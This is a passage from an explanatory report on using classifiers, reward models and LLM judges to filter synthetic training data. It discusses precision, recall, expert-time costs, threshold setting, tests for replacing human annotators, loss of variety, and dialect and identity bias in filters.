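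West and colleagues trained separate critics for four sources of statements, using 2,000 judgements for each: 1,400 for training, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. Keeping only the half of the statements that each critic rated highest raised the share people accepted from 84.0% to 88.7% for human-written statements, from 79.3% to 90.7% for GPT-3, from 71.7% to 88.0% for the open model GPT-J, and from 64.7% to 84.7% for T5-11B, an older Google model. The gap between the best and worst source shrank from 19 points to 6, so a weaker model that costs little to run can match a stronger one if it generates enough candidates.

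At the strictest setting, people accepted all the GPT-3 statements that the critic kept. The critic kept only 30 statements, 10% of a test set of 300, so the true acceptance rate could still be 90%.

Each source had its own critic, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-3's critic would have judged T5's output. A team that upgrades its author but keeps the old reviewer has the same uncertainty. A few hundred new judgements are enough for a useful check, because with 100 good candidates in the sample, the standard error of a recall of 0.73 is about 4.4 percentage points.

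### Trained classifier, reward model or LLM judge

Someone building a filter today has more options than BERT and ALBERT. A trained classifier is still sensible when there are thousands of labels and millions of candidates, because it takes little compute to run. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between two outputs and then scores each new output. The scores only rank outputs, so someone still has to use labelled examples to decide which score is good enough. An LLM judge needs only a written description of the standard, so it is the quickest to set up, but also the easiest to use without testing it first.

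When a program can check an answer, people and models may both be unnecessary. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) assesses synthetic records of how AI agents use software tools. By default, an LLM judge decides whether each record accomplishes its task, but users can substitute a rule-based checker if they have one. Few such rules exist for judging replies to hate speech.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, measured what LLM judges add when used one after another. They were building test data for models that grade customer-service agents. An agent did the same task twice, instructed to perform at two different levels out of bad, acceptable and good, for example by being cold in one conversation and warm in the other. The researchers labelled the conversation with the higher instructed level as the better one. These labels were sometimes wrong, since agents don't always follow such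 instructions. Two small LLM judges compared the conversations in turn, and the researchers kept a pair only if both judges agreed with its label. Six people, in panels of three, then judged 150 of the unfiltered pairs, and each panel's majority vote decided whether the label was right.

| Stage | Pairs left | Labels people agreed with (95% range) | Correct pairs this judge passed | Wrong pairs this judge passed |
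|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 150 | 73.3% (66–80%) | – | – |
| After the first judge | 114 | 84.2% (76–90%) | 87% | 45% |
| After the second judge | 104 | 84.6% (76–90%) | 92% | 89% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. The first judge did nearly all the useful filtering. The second rejected ten pairs, eight of which had correct labels. Ten rejections are too few for a firm conclusion, but the second judge passed 92% of the correct pairs and 89% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. One likely reason is that pairs that mislead one language model often mislead another.

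When a pair failed, the system generated a new one from the same instructions, up to twice. The pass rate fell from 68% on the first attempt to 45% and then 36%, presumably because the difficult tasks were left over. Retries supplied 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, but the human reviewers checked only first attempts. If the base rate was lower among retries, precision was too, and the 84.6% precision figure is probably somewhat too high for the whole dataset. But the dataset cost only $23.63, or 2.4 cents per pair, so its makers could afford to discard many pairs.

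Chang and colleagues then had 25 models score each conversation separately and counted how often the better one in a pair got the higher score. Tied scores, which ranged from 3% to 57% of pairs depending on the model, were the strongest predictor of a low result. Frequent ties are also a problem in a filter, because they leave few places to set a threshold. Larger models generally did better, but the small GPT-5.4 nano did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, at 85.1%. Roughly 15% of the labels were wrong, so a judge that always agreed with the human majority would have scored about the same, and the result doesn't mean that the model is wrong 15% of the time.

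A filter can also be precise and still discard many good items. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) generated simple factual statements from databases, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog", and combined them into logic tests. An LLM judge kept an item only if its statements were grammatical, unambiguous, true and about something well known. Two annotators also judged 50 unfiltered items from each of five datasets. Each annotator accepted at least 88% of the items the LLM judge had passed, and in one dataset both accepted all of them.

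In that dataset, however, the annotators had accepted 43 of the 50 items and the model only 28, so 15 good items were lost. In another, the annotators accepted 39 and the model 22. The researchers detected this loss only because they had sampled items before filtering. The precision figures are rough estimates. The 88% is 22 items out of 25, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a person

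These percentages aren't enough to determine whether a model can replace human reviewers. People disagree with one another, so a person wouldn't score 100% either, and the right target depends on the task. Instead of using a fixed target, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether the model agrees with the rest of a group of people about as well as an individual member does.

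In a hypothetical test, three NGO operators and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 candidates as acceptable or not.

1. Set one operator aside. For each candidate, count how many of the other two agree with the model, and how many agree with the operator who was set aside.
2. Compare the two counts. Say the model does better on 10 candidates, the operator does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The model is then at least as good on 85% of candidates and the operator on 90%, so the operator leads by 5 points.
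3. Allow the model a handicap, written ε, because it costs less than a person. The researchers suggest 0.2 if it would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the operator's lead is reliably smaller than ε. In this example the lead has a standard error of 5 points. With ε at 0.2 the lead is three standard errors below the limit, so the model wins. With ε at 0.1 it is only one standard error below, and the model doesn't win.
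5. Repeat this for the other two operators, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the group, which here means two of the three.

The researchers recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. ε is largest for experts because their time costs most. But an expert's mistakes may also do the most damage, so someone filtering medical text might reasonably want a smaller ε.

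Their results show why a fixed target would mislead. In a task about how two words are related, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority answer only 39% of the time and still passed, because pairs of people agreed 33% of the time. In a comparison of chatbot conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. The experts agreed on 66% of their judgements, but the dataset was small, so GPT-4o may have failed only because there was too little evidence. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompting.

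The test requires the same people to label every item, and many projects don't work that way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three researchers from the earlier paper, removes that requirement. The method draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. It repeats this hundreds of times. The model passes if disagreement grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04.

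In simulations with 100 items, a model that was more accurate than the people passed the test 88% of the time, and a less accurate one passed less than 5% of the time. On a real dataset of small photographs with known answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes meaningless when people barely agree, because even random answers can't lower agreement much further. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

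They ran it with 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because when several prompts are tried on the same items, the best result is sometimes due to luck. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

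Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on anything else. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on the persuasiveness and hate speech datasets, which are probably the closest of the 20 datasets to judging counter-narratives.

A model that fails the comparison with people can still be a useful filter when experts check the text it lets through. The 2020 classifier raised the share of replies that operators accepted, but it missed many of the replies they wanted. Passing the comparison shows only that a model can replace the people it was compared with. If those people are non-experts, the model will reproduce their standard, which in 2020 often differed from the operators'.

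Nobody could run either test on the operators' own judgements from that trial, because only one operator saw each pair. Having three operators judge the same 100 unfiltered pairs would have made both tests possible. This would have taken just under three hours of expert time in total, at the roughly 34 seconds they seem to have spent on each unfiltered pair. The same labels would also have given the classifier's recall and false-pass rate, measured against the experts' judgements.

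## When does a filter save human work?

Running a filter takes resources, and the author has to replace every good candidate the filter rejects. Whether the filter saves work overall depends on a few measurable quantities.

Let b be the base rate, r the filter's recall and s its pass rate. Generating one candidate takes g, reviewing it takes v, and having an expert check and edit it takes e. All three must be in the same unit, such as dollars or seconds of expert time.

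Without a filter, each candidate costs g + e and experts accept a share b of them. One accepted item therefore costs

(g + e) / b.

With a filter, each candidate costs g + v, plus e for the share s that reaches an expert. The accepted items are the good candidates that pass, a share b·r of the total. One accepted item then costs

(g + v + s·e) / (b·r).

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, b is 0.3, s is 0.4 and r is 0.8. If an expert takes 60 seconds to check each candidate and we count no other time, getting one accepted item takes 200 seconds on average without the filter and 100 with it.

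Setting the second expression below the first and rearranging gives the condition for the filter to pay:

v + (1 − r)·g < (r − s)·e.

Without a filter, the team would need only r candidates for each one it now generates to get the same number of accepted items, but an expert would have to look at all of them. The filter therefore saves r − s expert looks per candidate, but requires one review and 1 − r extra candidates. In the example, it saves 0.4 looks per candidate, or 24 seconds of expert time. If generation is free, the filter is worth using as long as a review costs less than 24 seconds of expert time.

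When generating and reviewing cost almost nothing, the condition simplifies to r > s. Precision is b·r/s, so this means precision must exceed the base rate b. Even a weak filter then saves expert time if it does better than picking candidates at random, but the team loses a share 1 − r of its good candidates.

### What the 2020 filters saved

Tekiroğlu and colleagues report the pass rate as a share of all candidates, non-expert time per *passed* pair, and expert time apparently per *accepted* pair. The table converts them all to figures per accepted pair. Each candidate needed two non-expert scores of 35 seconds each, or 70 seconds in total. For the strict threshold, dividing this by the pass rate gives the published 703 seconds per passed pair, and dividing again by the 72% acceptance rate gives 976 seconds per accepted pair.

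| Route | Accepted per 1,000 candidates | Good pairs lost | Non-expert seconds per accepted pair | All human seconds per accepted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 450 | – | – | 76 |
| Classifier | 252 | 44% | – | 68 |
| Non-experts, lenient | 176 | 61% | 398 | 470 |
| Non-experts, strict | 72 | 84% | 976 | 1,025 |

The loss estimates depend on the assumption that operators would have accepted 45% of the candidates in every condition. This may not hold for the classifier, whose candidates came from a different batch. With about 100 judgements per condition, the classifier's loss of 44% could plausibly be anything from 27% to 57%.

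For each accepted pair, the strict filter saved 27 seconds of expert time but took non-experts twice as long as the 480 seconds an operator needed to write a reply unaided. To break even, a second of expert time would have to be worth 36 seconds of non-expert time. The lenient filter saved only 4 seconds, and its ratio is about 100. If the published expert times are per pair reviewed rather than per pair accepted, the strict filter saved 101 seconds per accepted pair and its ratio falls to about 10, which is still too high unless experts are almost impossible to get.

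The classifier looks much better, but its column leaves out the work of building it. Its training labels came from the non-experts, who spent roughly 54 hours scoring the whole pool. At 8 seconds saved per accepted pair, the classifier makes up for those hours only after about 24,000 accepted pairs, or 2,400 if expert time is worth ten times as much as non-expert time. The researchers needed the scores for their other experiments anyway. A team that collects labels only to train a filter should do this calculation first, because the filter may not be worth building for a small dataset.

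### Work that a filter can't remove

The formula treats e as fixed, but it probably isn't. The 2020 operators seem to have spent longer on each pair that the classifier had passed (43 seconds) than on each unfiltered pair (34 seconds). With five operators this may be chance, but a real difference is plausible because a filter mostly removes candidates that an expert could reject at a glance and leaves those that take some thought.

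It helps to split the expert's time in two. If an accepted item takes a seconds, a rejected one takes d seconds and precision is p, expert time per accepted item is

a + d·(1 − p)/p.

A filter mainly reduces the second term. If most of the work is editing, even a perfect filter saves little.

*SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) describes a pipeline where this mattered. A Google language model with 137 billion parameters listed attributes of fictional people, such as name, birthplace and occupation, and then wrote short biographies based on the lists. Paid raters in Hyderabad corrected or discarded each item, with no filter to screen the items first.

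| | Attribute lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 2,793 | 8,304 |
| Discarded as unsalvageable | 2.3% | 43% |
| Edited | 44% | 55% |
| Average time per item | 154 seconds | 239 seconds |

A filter would have saved little work on the attribute lists, because the raters looked at only 1.02 lists for each one they kept. A perfect filter could have saved at most about 4 seconds per list.

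The biographies seem to be a much better case for a filter, since the raters discarded nearly half of them. If the average of 239 seconds per draft includes discarded drafts, the raters spent 423 seconds for each biography they kept. The time a filter could have saved depends on how quickly they gave up on bad drafts, which Yuan and colleagues don't report. Raters could discard anything they couldn't fix within two minutes. A perfect filter would have saved 92 seconds (22%) per biography kept if each discard took the full two minutes, but only 23 seconds (5%) if each took 30 seconds.

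The rest of the human work was editing. The average draft had 234 words and the average finished biography had 112, largely because the model added details that weren't in the attribute list. A better author would have saved more labour here than any reviewer. Nobody timed the raters writing biographies from scratch, so it's unknown how much labour the drafts themselves saved.

### When candidates and reviews aren't free

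In 2020 it was reasonable to treat g as zero because the candidates were only a sentence or two long. A long mathematical solution costs more to generate, and the usual procedure wastes money by finishing every solution before checking any of it. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) moves part of the filter into generation. It applies simple rules to the problem before the model starts a solution, then to the solution halfway through and at the end. The rules detect errors such as faulty arithmetic and absurdly large numbers, and a failed check stops the attempt.

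In one example, a program has 60 downloads in its first month and four times as many in its second. The model multiplies 60 by three instead of four. The halfway check stops it after 254 tokens (words or pieces of words). Without the check, it generates 875 tokens and gives a wrong answer.

The expected saving at each stage is the work that stage requires times the probability that an earlier check has already stopped the attempt. If the second half of a solution takes 400 tokens and 40% of attempts fail a check at the halfway point, the check saves an average of 160 tokens per attempt. Early checks save more than equally accurate late ones.

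Chowdhury and colleagues report savings of 11% to 77% across five small models and seven sets of problems, nearly all of them mathematical. But they compare all five models with a single set of baseline figures, so some of the difference may come from the models. In a more informative test, they let one model finish 1,000 solutions per problem set, then worked out which ones the early checks would have stopped. On average, the checks would have stopped 3.2% of the good solutions and missed 8.7% of the bad ones. A solution counted as good if it passed the system's own final checks, so these error rates would probably be higher if an expert judged the solutions.

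| Setting for the halfway check (one problem set) | Good solutions lost | Bad solutions missed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 22% |
| 50% (the default) | 3.1% | 7.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 58% |

Although the 80% setting loses some good solutions, it still uses the fewest tokens per good solution, about 47% of the full amount, compared with 60% for the default. The researchers preferred the default because its accuracy on the problem set was 0.57 rather than 0.56, but that difference is too small to favor either setting.

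They also argue that stopping early cannot bias the quality of the solutions that remain. The theorem they use doesn't show that, because it concerns the average over all attempts, stopped or not. The solutions that pass a useful filter must be better than average, and they may differ from the rest in other ways too.

Machine review usually costs far less than expert review. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) considers proposals for research time at large scientific facilities, and estimates that one human review costs $54.90 and one comparison of two proposals by a language model costs $0.0046. Comparing every pair among 70 proposals takes 2,415 comparisons and costs about $11, against roughly $3,800 for one human review of each. The choice of method still affects the cost, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proposals.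 For citation checking, *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that each entry costs cents with a single language model call and a fraction of a cent with rule-based tools. Letting the model use tools multiplies its cost by two to five without a proportional gain.

Reviewing can also cost far more than generating. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating about 106,000 conversations, each with two alternative replies, cost $15.56, while having a larger model choose the better replies cost $1,052.67. The larger model voted 32 times on each pair. About 92% of its votes agreed with the majority, so far fewer votes would probably have given the same result for most pairs.

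### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a reviewer scores 1,000 candidates. Of the 100 with high scores, 90 are good, as are 150 of the 300 with middle scores and 60 of the 600 with low scores. An expert takes 30 seconds to check each candidate, and running the reviewer is free. The table shows how many seconds of expert time each accepted item takes at three score thresholds.

| Cost of generating a candidate | Pass high scores only | Pass high and middle | Pass everything |
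|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **33** | 50 | 100 |
| 10 seconds' worth | 144 | **92** | 133 |
| 100 seconds' worth | 1,144 | 467 | **433** |

As candidates take longer to produce, the best threshold falls, until using no filter takes the least time. In general, the threshold should keep falling as long as the next group of candidates takes less time per accepted item than the current average. When a candidate takes 10 seconds to produce, that average is 144 seconds. The middle group should pass the filter because it takes 60 seconds of expert time per accepted item, but the low group should not because it takes 300.

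If generating candidates costs nothing, the threshold with the highest precision always has the lowest cost per item, even when few candidates pass. Choosing a threshold by cost per item therefore favors stock replies, just as choosing by precision does.

A higher threshold also makes sense when experts are scarce, provided there are enough candidates. An expert working eight hours a day can review 960 items. In the example, the expert accepts 288 of them without a filter and 864 if only high-scoring items pass, but the author then has to write 9,600 candidates a day instead of 960.

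In an author-reviewer pipeline, candidates that experts have no time to check stay unused, which is much safer than having a team check AI drafts that will go out anyway. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this second kind of team as a queue. When the team is overloaded, it makes sense for reviewers to check only the riskiest drafts and let the others through unread, and some of the errors they miss come back later as extra work.

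Their model also shows why average time per item can mislead. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 2 minutes to check, but one time in 20 an error gets through and takes another 100 minutes to repair. The average falls to 7 minutes. But if the team was busy half the time before using AI, their formula shows the average wait before anyone starts on a task rising from 5 minutes to 20, because the occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. If the team was already busy 95% of the time, the wait falls from 95 minutes to 74. The AI drafts help most when the team is close to overload.

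Harm can be included in the threshold directly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. Let q be the probability that a candidate is good, V the value of one more accepted item, m the chance that an expert fails to catch a bad one, and H the harm it then does. Passing the candidate is worthwhile if q·V exceeds e + (1 − q)·m·H, which means

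q > (e + m·H) / (V + m·H).

If an expert takes 30 seconds to review a candidate and an accepted item is worth 120 seconds, the filter should pass candidates with more than a 25% chance of being good. If experts also miss one bad item in 20, and each miss takes two hours to fix, the expected repair time per bad item reviewed (m·H) is 360 seconds and the threshold rises to 81%.

The rule only works if q is a realistic probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be. The 2020 classifier learned from equal numbers of good and bad pairs. If half of the candidates are good, a score of 0.75 from such a classifier means odds of three to one that a candidate is good. If only 10% are good, the same evidence gives odds of one to three, or a probability of 25%. Elkan recommends training on the natural mixture of good and bad examples and applying the costs afterwards.

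At the other extreme, a single good item, such as a proof of an open conjecture, is worth a great deal. V is then so large that the threshold should be close to zero. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore first limit the loss of valid proofs, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

Moving the filter's threshold to reject more invalid proofs also rejects more valid ones. Taking more votes from the same judge helped only up to a point. Having a model search each proof for specific errors, then check separately whether each alleged error was real and serious, worked better. On a set of research-level problems, with the loss of valid proofs held to 5%, this method rejected 58% of invalid proofs, compared with 36% for a vote among 16 judgements by the same model.

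If one proof in 100 is valid, an expert without a filter reads 100 proofs for each valid one. By Nie and colleagues' formula, the inverse of precision, the vote reduces that to 68 and the better filter to 45. Both save real work, but the expert still has a lot to read. The researchers chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for the test, so the loss of valid proofs could exceed 5% on new ones.

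### What a fixed budget buys

All these calculations treat accepted items as equally valuable. Banerjee and colleagues instead fixed the budget and measured how good a model the data produced. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of replies with the better one marked. People marked some of the pairs, at an estimated $1.30 each, and a model wrote and marked the others for one or two cents each. So $100 bought 76 human-marked pairs or thousands of synthetic ones.

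At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and after that more data helped little or did harm. The model Olmo 3 won 88% of comparisons with reference replies at its best, but only 79% after training on $1,000 of synthetic data. This is probably because all the examples came from one small model, so later ones added little that was new.

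Models trained on human data improved more slowly than those trained on synthetic data, but for longer. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarizing text. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. After training on $300 of human summaries, Qwen 2.5 won 20% of comparisons, down from 41%, and it needed about 6,000 examples to recover. Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

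A low cost per accepted item is therefore a good reason to buy the first few thousand items, but a weaker reason to buy more from the same author. Returns may well run out at a different point for larger models or a stronger author. A language model also judged the comparisons, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The training data included no machine drafts corrected by experts, so the study compares two alternatives to an author-reviewer pipeline but doesn't test the pipeline itself.

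## Does filtering make the data narrower?

Cost per accepted item counts the tenth copy of a good reply the same as the first. A filter that passes only safe, familiar candidates can therefore score well on this measure while making the dataset less useful. This seems to have happened in the 2020 trial, where the repetition rate rose from 3.56 with no reviewer to 5.70 at the strict non-expert threshold, and novelty fell from 0.73 to 0.65. West and colleagues worried that their critic would also keep only "safe" statements, but they found the opposite.

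| Version | Statements | Distinct statements | Share distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered GPT-3 output | 6.5 million | 4.38 million | 67% |
| Lightest filter | 5.1 million | 3.68 million | 72% |
| | 4.4 million | 3.25 million | 74% |
| | 3.0 million | 2.33 million | 78% |
| Strictest filter | 2.5 million | 2.00 million | 80% |
| Human-written collection | 0.6 million | 0.56 million | 93% |

The share of distinct statements rose with every step, although their number fell by more than half. West and colleagues called the result surprising and said it needed further study.

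### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is that the two author models made different kinds of mistakes. West and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 used common sentence structures when its statements made no sense, so removing the bad statements also removed repetition. GPT-2's bad replies to hate speech seem to have gone wrong in many different ways, and nonsense of that kind counts as novel. Some of the novelty lost in 2020 may therefore have been nonsense.

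*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a case similar to GPT-3's, in which questions and answers about German law were generated at four levels of difficulty. An LLM judge that saw only the text of the statute kept 23,905 of 31,777 items. Most rejections were at the two easiest levels, where redundant paraphrases were most common, and all 441 items at the hardest level passed. This looks good for variety, though the judge may have missed errors at the hardest level.

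Another explanation is that annotators have to agree. Tekiroğlu and colleagues looked through the replies that passed the strict threshold and found many more generic ones, such as "This is not true." They think two annotators agree on such replies more easily. Suppose each annotator approves a generic reply 90% of the time and a more specific one 60% of the time. With one annotator, the generic reply is 1.5 times as likely to pass. If both have to approve and they judge independently, the chances are 81% and 36%, so the generic reply is 2.25 times as likely to pass.

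West and colleagues trained their critic on one person's opinion of each statement, so no statement needed two people's approval. But the critic still learns to predict how likely a worker is to accept a statement, and a high cutoff favours statements that hardly anyone would reject. Requiring agreement is therefore unlikely to explain alone why the two results are opposite.

How the researchers measured variety probably matters more. West and colleagues compared each statement only with others about the same event and the same relation, such as how X feels afterwards. They removed statements until no two of the rest had a BLEU score, which measures shared wording, of 0.5 or more, and counted what was left as distinct. GPT-3's output averaged 5.6 statements for each combination of event and relation. The strictest filter left about 2.2, and a smaller group has fewer chances to contain near-copies.

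For example, suppose three of six statements are near-copies of one another. Four of the six are then distinct, or 67%. If someone keeps two of the six at random, both will be near-copies one time in five, so on average 1.8 of the two are distinct, or 90%. Random removal in this example raises the distinct share more than the critic did, which raised it from 67% to 80%. The real effect of chance was probably smaller, because the critic also rejected whole groups whose event was odd. But without a random subset of the same size for comparison, the rise to 80% is weak evidence that the critic selected for variety.

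The share of distinct statements also doesn't capture repetition across events, because "X feels lonely" makes a new statement each time it follows a different event. GPT-3 wrote about 1.03 million statements about how X feels after something happens, but they contain only about 2,000 different inferences, or one for every 500 statements. The human-written collection has about 12,000 different inferences in 62,000 statements, or about one for every five.

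The repetition rate used in 2020 detects a stock phrase that recurs under different messages, and it doesn't automatically fall when a dataset shrinks. The 2020 result is therefore more convincing evidence of narrowing, though it came from much less text. If the researchers used only the roughly 100 pairs per condition that operators saw, each figure is based on about 2,000 words. The same filter could also produce both results, since it might remove near-copies within each group while letting through more of the same safe answers across groups.

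### Filtering for difficulty instead of correctness

A filter can select for something other than correctness. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used one to select examples that a trained model was uncertain about, and relied on people to judge whether the examples were correct.

Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "1 percent of the seats were vacant" implies that 99 percent were occupied. The existing MultiNLI dataset (the MNLI on which West and colleagues first trained their critic) has 393,000 training examples written by crowd workers, who often relied on a few writing habits to save time. Models learn those habits as shortcuts and fail on examples that lack them. The new dataset was meant to contain fewer shortcuts.

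1. The researchers trained a classifier on MultiNLI for five epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a copy after each one. They picked the quarter of examples where the classifier's confidence in the right answer had varied most between epochs. For each of these, they found four others that had the same label and that the classifier represented in a similar way.
2. They showed each group of five to GPT-3 and asked for more of the same kind. This produced 372,404 new pairs of sentences.
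3. Simple rules removed failures, including 79,278 pairs that consisted of the same sentence twice and 4,732 copies of the examples GPT-3 had seen. From the remaining 287,241 pairs, the researchers kept the half on which the saved copies of the classifier varied most.
4. Crowd workers labelled the pairs, with the option to revise or discard them.

The filter in the third step gives each pair x the score

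σ(x) = max over labels y of SD over epochs e of pₑ(y | x),

where pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the copy saved after epoch e gives to label y, and SD is the standard deviation. In this invented example, the classifier keeps changing its mind:

| Label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
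| Contradicts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The pair scores 0.28, the largest of the three. A pair on which the probability of "follows" rose from 0.95 to 0.99 would score about 0.01, and the filter would probably discard it. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so it works on unlabelled text. But it doesn't distinguish hard pairs from muddled ones, so people have to check the result.

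Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. The researchers dropped a pair if either worker discarded it. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the pair, because workers who could revise freely tended to reintroduce the old shortcuts. They kept 107,885 pairs (90.87%), of which 3.54% had been revised. Generation cost $678, and the reviews cost about $28,000 at 12 cents each.

The filter found ambiguous cases. In one, the premise says that violent crime has dropped "by almost half" and the hypothesis says it has not dropped by half, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis follows from the premise or contradicts it. When two of the researchers relabelled 80 pairs on which the workers had disagreed, they agreed with each other on only 49%.

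A model trained on the new data did better than one trained on MultiNLI on all eight tests drawn from other sources, even though it was trained on about a quarter as many examples. On HANS, which tests whether a model relies on words the two sentences share, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%. On Adversarial NLI, where people wrote examples to fool existing models, it rose from 32%, about the same as guessing, to 41%. But on MultiNLI's own test questions, accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

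These gains were measured for the whole pipeline. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to build a second dataset without the filter, so the choice of examples to imitate may account for most of the improvement. The filter's score is also only a rough estimate of the variation the researchers would have seen if the examples had been in the training data. In a check on 3,928 examples, the correlation between the two was 0.53.

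The dataset was also broader than MultiNLI in that it had fewer shortcuts. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis could guess the label 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a MultiNLI sample of the same size. But the dataset was narrower geographically, since 46% of the places it mentioned were in the United States, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

### Whose language gets through

Liu and colleagues chose what their filter would reward, but other filters favor some traits by accident. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three classifiers that score the educational value of web pages to select training data for language models. They had a model rewrite 100,000 pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a 0-to-5 scale, and roughly 5% to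 7% of pages went from fail to pass, depending on the classifier. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, so some of the increase may be deserved. Still, a filter that favors encyclopedic prose will tend to discard text by people who write differently.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. One of them, C4, drops every page that contains a word on a blocklist. By the paper's counts, this removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had identified as African American Language. The dialect made up about 0.03% of the web collection FineWeb, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed one of the educational classifiers. The paper also tested 16 automatic filters on web pages in African American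 Language and White Mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

The dialect classifier makes these figures uncertain. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 pages it had picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to remove. The blocklist also removed many offensive and stereotyped pages, as intended.

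Comparing two versions of the same text avoids this problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. They then checked how often 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal in response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN in response to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

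All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, only six models clearly scored the mainstream version higher, while nine scored the African American one higher. Stilted machine translation may therefore explain some of the apparent penalty, though this test was also flawed because the human-written texts lacked the prompts that reward models are normally given. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found similarly mixed results in later reward models. They scored individual words found only in the African American variety higher than words found only in the standard one, but penalized the dialect in full reasoning problems, by an amount that depended on the task and the model. So the evidence doesn't support assuming a fixed penalty and correcting for it, and each filter needs to be tested separately.

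Filters can also treat a text differently depending on who it is about. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that block unsafe text while a chatbot is in use. The table shows how often the three guardrails and one of the filters, a list of sexual words, flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

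| | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 77% | 49% | 61% | 47% |
| Llama-Guard | 38% | 22% | 30% | 19% |
| MD-Judge | 48% | 33% | 43% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 44% | 57% | 42% |

The rates are this high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Llama-Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, against 26% for other regions, but two other filters flagged only 8% and 0.4% of the same sentences. A list of slurs flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people. The bias therefore isn't universal. Some of it may also come from the topics of the pages, since the researchers didn't test the same sentence with only the group changed.

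Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' usual error rate. Still, it suggests that a flag from one of these systems is a poor reason to discard a text unread.

Most of this evidence is about web text, but the problem could be worse for counter-narratives. A good reply to a hateful message often has to name the group under attack. A reviewer that penalizes such names would discard specific replies but pass "Evidence please?", which names no group.

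A single recall figure can hide this. Suppose experts would accept 900 candidates in mainstream English and 100 in a dialect. A filter that passes 747 of the first group and 53 of the second has 80% recall overall but only 53% for the dialect. Detecting such gaps requires enough candidates from the smaller group in the unfiltered sample that experts label.

### Keeping variety in a single pass

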